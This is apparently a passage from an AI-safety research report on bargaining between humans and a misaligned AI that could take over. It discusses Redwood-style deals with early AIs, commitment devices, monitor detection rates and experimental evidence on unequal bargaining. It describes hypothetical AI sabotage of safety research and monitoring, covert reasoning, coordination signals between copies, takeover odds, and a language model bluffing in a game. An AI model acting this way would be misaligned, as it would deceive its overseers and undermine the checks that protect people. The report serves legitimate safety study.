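If later terms will be worse, humans have a reason to negotiate early. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) makes this argument about rival great powers. In its example, the United States and China each have an even chance of ending up with 10,000 units of resources while the other gets 1. If both care mainly about the order of magnitude of what they get, each values that gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units, so both would much prefer an even split of 5,000 each. Both would still accept that split if one side's chance of winning were as high as about 92%. The expected gain from a deal shrinks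 as it becomes clearer who will win.

An even split agreed under uncertainty must still hold once the uncertainty is gone. Forethought acknowledges that a power confident it could take most of the resources would have a strong reason to break the agreement.

Redwood Research avoids part of this difficulty by proposing deals with AIs that will probably never be strong. It defines an early misaligned AI as one with at most about a 1% chance of getting significant control of the future, either directly or through a successor that shares its goals. In its scenario, one model automates software engineering in March 2028 and quietly sabotages safety research, but never attempts a takeover. Its successor, deployed that December, eventually takes over. The developers might have prevented the takeover by paying the earlier model to reveal what it knew.

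With a 1% chance of winning, the AI in the running example would lose more than it gained by fighting, so humans don't have to pay it to keep the peace. They would be paying for help against later AIs:

- demonstrating that it is misaligned, for example by showing that it can reason covertly
- ending its sabotage of safety research, capability tests and the monitoring of other models
- disclosing security holes, and the signals its copies use to coordinate
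- contributing research ideas and strategic advice.

An early AI might accept a deal because its alternatives are poor. More capable models will soon replace it, so without one it can influence the future only if a successor takes over and advances the early AI's goals. Redwood Research considers this unlikely because the successor may have different goals, has made no agreement to reward its predecessor, and would be hard for the early AI to align in secret. The early AI can already negotiate with humans, however.

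Suppose the early AI thinks there is a 20% chance that a successor takes over and a 5% chance that such a successor would give it all the resources. It then expects 1% of the resources without a deal. If it values resources linearly and thinks humans are 50% likely to keep their promise, promising it slightly more than 2% is enough. Now suppose its help would add ten percentage points to the chance that humans later face an AI with p at 0.4 instead of 0.95. The highest human share would be 65% at the lower p and 10% at the higher one, so the help could add 5.5 percentage points to the expected human share. Humans could give the early AI the full 2% and still have more than they would without its help.

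Humans can offer less in such deals when the AIs have different goals. Suppose twenty AIs with unrelated goals have a 50% chance of taking over together and would divide the proceeds equally. Each then has an expected share of 2.5%. If one informant could expose the plot, humans would only need to offer one AI more than that. If all twenty had the same goal, each would count the others' winnings as its own, so the offer would have to be worth more than 50%.

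### Whether an early AI would trust the offer

Redwood Research sees the credibility of human promises as the central obstacle. Because AIs cannot enforce a contract in court, Redwood suggests that the developer donate to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. The AI would then mainly have to trust the foundation. Most of the money would stay in escrow until humans had better tools for checking whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. This would not attract an AI that wanted its payment soon.

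Negotiation is also riskier for the AI than for its developers. Asking for terms might reveal that the AI is misaligned, leaving it with nothing to bargain with. It may not remember the conversation afterward, while the developers keep the transcript. A company could reduce this risk by promising any AI that helps before an agreement enough compensation that it would not regret helping. But the AIs with the most aggressive goals would then receive the most, because they gave up the most by helping.

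The AI may also be unable to deliver its side of the deal. A commenter on Redwood Research's proposal warns that the AI might have no evidence of its misalignment that would convince skeptics, which would make its confession much less valuable. The commenter suggests paying the AI something for a confession and more for proof.

*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* treats the credibility problem as easier to solve than earlier work did. It favors deals that both sides can verifiably complete soon, which don't depend on what humans will do decades later. For example, a company can give an AI extra computing time this week, but it cannot guarantee the AI a share of resources that the company may never control.

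Even a deal that goes perfectly does not bind the next AI. It does give humans better information and safer systems, which may keep down a later AI's chance of winning, p. But if a misaligned successor still reaches p = 0.95, it will concede humans a share of at most 0.10.

### What could bind a stronger AI

The stronger AI would keep its promise if breaking it would leave the AI worse off. Forethought discusses several ways for great powers to arrange this, some of which apply to an AI takeover better than others.

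Two powers could grow at the same rate and punish small violations before they became large. This works only if each can observe the other's capabilities, both value future cooperation, and no single violation is decisive. An AI with a 95% chance of winning a war doesn't meet the last condition, because its first serious violation would probably end the contest. A short agreement with a fixed expiry date doesn't help humans either, because the new terms would reflect the AI's greater strength, and both sides might spend the years before it expired racing to improve their positions.

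Automatic penalties are more promising. Each side could install a device that would damage its own assets if it broke the agreement. At p = 0.95, a device that would destroy 0.30 of the resources if the AI attacked would raise the highest human share from 0.10 to 0.40. But if the AI had a 90% chance of disabling the device first, the share would rise only to 0.13. Humans would also have to verify that the device worked as described, and Forethought expects such verification to be difficult even between states.

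The parties could instead build a joint enforcer, such as a military force run by AI systems designed to uphold the terms. Or they could merge some of their functions so that each came to rely on the other, as European states did with trade policy and currency. Such reliance would protect humans only until the AI could replace them, so the agreement would have to stop it from doing so.

Redwood Research hopes that an AI with a stake in a future run by humans would keep its word to protect that stake. This is a good reason for an AI that could not get more by force, but a weak one for an AI that could take everything, including the assets humans had set aside to pay it.

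Mohseni points out that the terms of a commitment device are themselves negotiated, so they reflect each side's strength when the device is built. He recommends building it while humans can still halt the transition. Even then, the device has to restrain an AI that may later outthink whoever enforces it.

### Who enforces the agreement

Mohseni's point about laws applies to any settlement. Once humans are too weak to enforce the settlement, it depends on another AI's attitude to humans or on a constraint inside the stronger AI. On this argument, a lasting bargain needs at least one aligned AI, even though bargaining was supposed to work with a misaligned one.

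Making an AI reliably keep one agreement may require less than full alignment. The AI could have any other goals, and trainers might find it easier to check whether it honored specific terms than whether it shared human values. But it would have to keep the agreement even when breaking it would let it achieve almost all its goals. Developers who could guarantee that would already have solved much of the problem that made bargaining necessary.

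The agreed share would also have to last as developers copied and modified the AI. Mohseni considers variants that grow in proportion to the resources they keep. An aligned variant that leaves humans 10% grows more slowly than a misaligned one that leaves them nothing, unless monitors punish the misaligned one enough. If monitors catch it half the time and remove 30% of its resources, it loses 15% on average, and misaligned variants die out while they are rare. If monitors catch it only 30% of the time, it loses 9% on average, and misaligned variants spread.

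The danger is greater if the monitors come from the AI population, because detection gets worse as misaligned variants become more common. With the same 10% share, 30% penalty and an initial detection rate of one half, misaligned variants take over once they make up more than a third of the population. Mohseni therefore recommends using monitors from outside the AI population. A smaller human share is easier to protect in this model, since the expected penalty only has to exceed what aligned variants give up. If the share were 1% and violators lost 30% of their resources when caught, monitors would need to catch just over one violator in thirty.

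## Comparing the model with observed bargaining between unequal sides

The bargaining model's predictions for a takeover have not been tested directly, because nobody has yet observed humans bargaining with an AI that could take over. But researchers have studied unequal bargaining between students, between states and between language models.

### Students dividing a prize

In *Balance of power and the propensity of conflict*, Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2015) had 288 students divide a prize of 549 points in pairs, with new partners in each of 30 rounds. If a pair failed to agree, both players bought tokens, and each player's chance of winning the whole prize equaled their share of the tokens. The stronger player paid less per token. If both players spend optimally, the stronger one should win 56% of fights at prices of 4 and 5, and 78% at prices of 2 and 7.

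For half the students, the laboratory acted as a simple mediator and proposed Nash's solution, which in this game gives each player a share of the prize equal to their chance of winning a fight. If either player rejected the proposal, a fight usually followed. In the other half, both players named their demands at the same time and fought if the demands added up to more than the prize.

| Result | Stronger player should win 56% | Stronger player should win 78% |
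|---|---|---|
| Pairs that fought, mediator's proposal | 33.6% | 35.9% |
| Pairs that fought, free demands | 26.9% | 53.2% |
| Weaker player's share in the proposal | 44% | 22% |
| Weaker player's share when free demands led to agreement | 49% | 32% |
| Weaker players who rejected the proposal | 29.7% | 32.9% |
| Stronger players who rejected the proposal | 9.1% | 8.6% |

Greater inequality made little difference to how often pairs fought when responding to the mediator's proposal, but it doubled how often they fought when they had to coordinate their own demands. Even when students saw the Nash division as a suggestion before naming their demands, 51.2% of the more unequal pairs fought.

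In this report's terms, the more unequal contest has a p of 0.78 and a cost of about 0.17 for each side, so the weaker player's share could range from 5% to 40%. The agreed share, 32%, is well above the midpoint. Stronger players got 312 points by agreeing, slightly less than the 319 they averaged by fighting, so the weaker players got the whole gain from peace, which is close to what the outside option principle predicts.

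However, the 32% covers only the pairs that agreed. In the majority that fought, weaker players averaged 3 points. Across all pairs, they averaged about 85 points, or 15% of the prize, which is less than the 122 points the mediator offered.

Herbst and colleagues also tried proposals that did not match the players' strength. When they offered stronger players 305 points in the more unequal contest, 45% refused. If the players had cared only about points, all of them would have refused, because a fight was worth 332 points in theory and about 319 in practice. Those who accepted gave up 2–5% of the prize. If an AI that was certain to win conceded 5% of the prize on top of its cost of fighting, the highest human share in the running example would double to 10%.

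An AI might not be so lenient. The students' roles changed at random, so a strong player could expect to be weak in a later round. Strong players also seem to have underestimated their advantage. The numbers they entered in an on-screen calculator implied about a 60% chance of winning, not 78%, although not everyone used the calculator.

The weaker players' refusals are harder to reconcile with the model. A third of the weaker players turned down 122 points for a fight worth 27 in theory. Herbst and colleagues suggest that these players cared about their standing relative to the other player, since only a fight gave them a chance to finish ahead. Their refusal rate fell to about 20% in later rounds, but humans facing a takeover would have no chance to practice.

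### Whether stubbornness pays

A reputation for refusing can raise what the other side offers. In *Side-Payments and the Costs of Conflict*, Kimbrough and Sheremeta (2013) studied equally strong players competing for 60 points. One player could offer the other a payment to give up the prize. In theory, each player could expect 15 points from a fight, so an offer of 15 should have been enough. The average offer was 26.2 points, but responders still rejected 32.5% of offers.

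The high offers made sense given those refusals. Responders accepted 17% of offers between 0 and 20 and 69% of offers between 20 and 40. Fighting left players with about 3.5 points on average. At those rates, a proposer could expect about 11 points from offering 15 and about 22 from offering 30.

In the running example, an AI that is certain to win still gets 0.95 by fighting, so it loses much less from a refusal. Suppose humans have a 17% chance of accepting a share of 0.01 and a 69% chance of accepting 0.03. The smaller offer is worth 0.957 to the AI and the larger one 0.964, so it would offer 0.03. Stubborn humans could therefore get more than the zero that theory predicts when the AI makes the final offer, but they would risk a war they would lose. They also could not make it worthwhile for the AI to offer more than 0.05.

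Kimbrough and Sheremeta also tested payments that did not bind the recipient, who could take the money and fight anyway. Only 14% of pairs then avoided a fight, compared with 68% when acceptance was binding. Proposers still made a positive offer 68.5% of the time, although in theory nobody should offer anything without a binding agreement. Players who fought spent less than players in a version without payments, perhaps because they took an offer as a sign of goodwill. An AI might instead treat an unenforceable payment as free resources.

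The loser of these contests could carry on as before in the next round, but humans could not do so after a takeover. Abbink (2019) reports an experiment with a more decisive attack. Players bought weapons, and the one with more could launch a strike that destroyed almost all of the victim's earning potential and its ability to strike back. A balance of power was effective in keeping the peace, and mutually beneficial trade made confrontation less likely. Both protections would weaken as an AI grew stronger and stopped needing human help.

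### Why weak states refuse strong ones

States have far more at stake than students, yet weak states still often refuse to give in. Compellence is the use of threats to make another state change its behavior, rather than to deter it from acting. *How Coercive Diplomacy Works* (2025) puts its historical success rate at only 35%. In *Coercion, Survival, and War*, Haun tries to explain why American efforts to coerce weak states work only about half the time. These figures probably understate the influence of power, because states that give way before anyone threatens them are easy to leave out of the count.

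Sechser (2010), in *Goliath's Curse*, attributes many of these refusals to reputation. A weak state that appeases an aggressor may look like an easy target for further demands. The stronger state can make up for this with a side payment or a smaller demand, but only if it recognizes how much the target values its reputation. Sechser argues that military strength contributes to the stronger side's information problems.

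The bargaining model can include this concern. Let R be what humans expect to lose later because they gave in now. They accept a settlement when

h − R ≥ 1 − p − c_H.

At p = 0.99 in the running example, humans need a share of at least R − 0.14. If R is 0.10, they would still accept any share. If R is 0.18, they need 0.04, which the AI would concede because its limit is 0.06. If R is more than 0.20, the sum of the two sides' costs, no settlement is possible. Reputation therefore raises the lowest share humans will accept but doesn't change the most the AI will give them.

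This effect depends on future demands. If one settlement decided control of the world for good, humans would have little left for a reputation to protect, and R would be close to zero. R could be larger if the AI took control through a series of small demands, or if humans expected to bargain with other AIs later. Even then, a far more capable AI might judge R better than a strong state does and offer just enough to overcome it.

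Haun adds that coercion may fail because the strong state wants a war and first makes demands it expects the weak state to reject, so that the rejection helps justify the war. Some failed negotiations between states are therefore poor evidence of what the stronger side would have accepted. An AI that did not need to justify itself to voters or allies might attack without making any demand.

### How often the weaker side wins

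Weak states may also refuse because their chances are better than they look. Arreguin-Toft, in *How the Weak Win Wars*, studied conflicts between opponents with very unequal resources. As the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences summarizes his results, weaker actors won nearly a third of 197 such conflicts between 1800 and 1998. A table in the French Ministry of Defence's *Fiche de lecture « How the Weak Win Wars »* (2013) shows how much this changed over time:

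| Period | Number of conflicts | Won by the weaker actor |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 11.8% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 20.5% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 34.9% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 51.2% |

An advantage in resources is therefore a poor guide to p. If humans had an 11.8% chance of winning, an AI that would lose 5% of the total by fighting would let them keep up to about 17%. With a chance of 51.2%, they could keep up to about 56%.

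Arreguin-Toft finds that the strong usually win when both sides fight in similar ways, while opposite approaches, such as guerrilla resistance to a conventional army, favor the weak. Humans might likewise improve their odds by avoiding the conflicts an AI would be best at, such as those fought over computer networks. But this would help less against an AI that could foresee the tactic and adapt.

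In many historical cases, the stronger side could also give up and go home. Arreguin-Toft contrasts the Soviet Union's defeat in Afghanistan after a decade with the United States' victory there in 2002 after a few months. But the Taliban outlasted the Americans too, and returned to power in 2021. Control of Afghanistan mattered little to either superpower compared with its other interests, whereas an AI fighting for control of the world would have no larger interest elsewhere.

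Weak parties have had protections that may be missing in an AI takeover. Foreign governments armed the Afghans who fought the Soviet Union. Byman and Waxman, cited in an H-Diplo/ISSF commentary on coercion, argue that opponents can hamper American operations by putting civilians in harm's way, because the United States is so averse to killing them. *Contra Schelling* argues that states now depend on each other in so many overlapping ways that coercion by the strongest has become less effective. An AI that was indifferent to human deaths and did not need allies would face none of this pressure.

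These win rates also come only from conflicts that took place. Weak parties with no hope of winning had more reason to submit, so those that fought probably had better odds than the rest. Their 51% success rate is therefore weak evidence about humans who face an AI with a 99% chance of victory.

### Language models that refuse peace

In *Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026), language models played a strategy game against each other. Fifteen models played 54 matches in June 2026 or earlier, each trying to destroy the opponent's base with tanks or a nuclear bomb. They could see only part of the map and could not see how much uranium the opponent had. They could send messages and propose settlements.

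The models accepted 1 of 14 peace proposals, 3 of 46 ceasefires and 3 of 59 ultimatums demanding surrender. The scoring is a simpler explanation for these refusals than a strong preference for fighting. A win was worth 3 points, a draw 1 and a loss 0, and peace counted as a draw. A player with more than a one-in-three chance of winning would therefore score more on average by refusing peace.

Two players who judged their odds correctly would almost never both want peace under these rules. Their chances of winning add up to 1 if somebody always wins, so at least one of them has an even chance or better and expects at least 1.5 points from fighting. In the bargaining model, fighting destroys part of the prize, but in this game the pair gets 2 points in total from peace and 3 from a decisive match. The model therefore predicts a low acceptance rate for this game, so the low rate is not evidence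 that AIs would refuse a settlement that left both sides better off than fighting.

Ceasefires also had a commitment problem. They stopped ordinary attacks for three turns but still allowed a nuclear launch, although the launch then required more uranium. A player who agreed could no longer send tanks to destroy the opponent's missile silo while the opponent prepared to launch.

Ultimatums are a better test of whether a losing side will give in. A player who surrendered got 0.5 points and the other got the full 3, so surrender made sense for a player with less than a one-in-six chance of winning. Players accepted only three ultimatums, but losing players often could not tell how badly they were doing. In all 46 matches that ended with a nuclear strike, the loser did not know that the bomb was on its way. Messages gave players little indication of who was ahead, since eventual losers made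 threats or boasts in 28% of their messages near the end and winners did so in 27%.

The only accepted peace came when DeepSeek V4 Pro threatened to launch. It claimed to have the 25 units of uranium it needed but had 24. GLM 5.2, which had 11, accepted the draw and explained that it could not have reached its opponent's silo in time. Both sides got the same number of points, even though DeepSeek V4 Pro was about to win.

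Ricci cautions that the sample is small, with individual models playing between 3 and 15 matches, and that the rules changed during the study. The prompt may also have discouraged settlement, because it named the two military routes to victory and described peace only as a way to force a draw. More importantly for a takeover, the models were broadly comparable in ability and could not negotiate how to divide the points. If DeepSeek V4 Pro had been 95% likely to win and able to propose any division of 3 points, it would have had no reason to leave GLM 5.2 more than 0.15 points.
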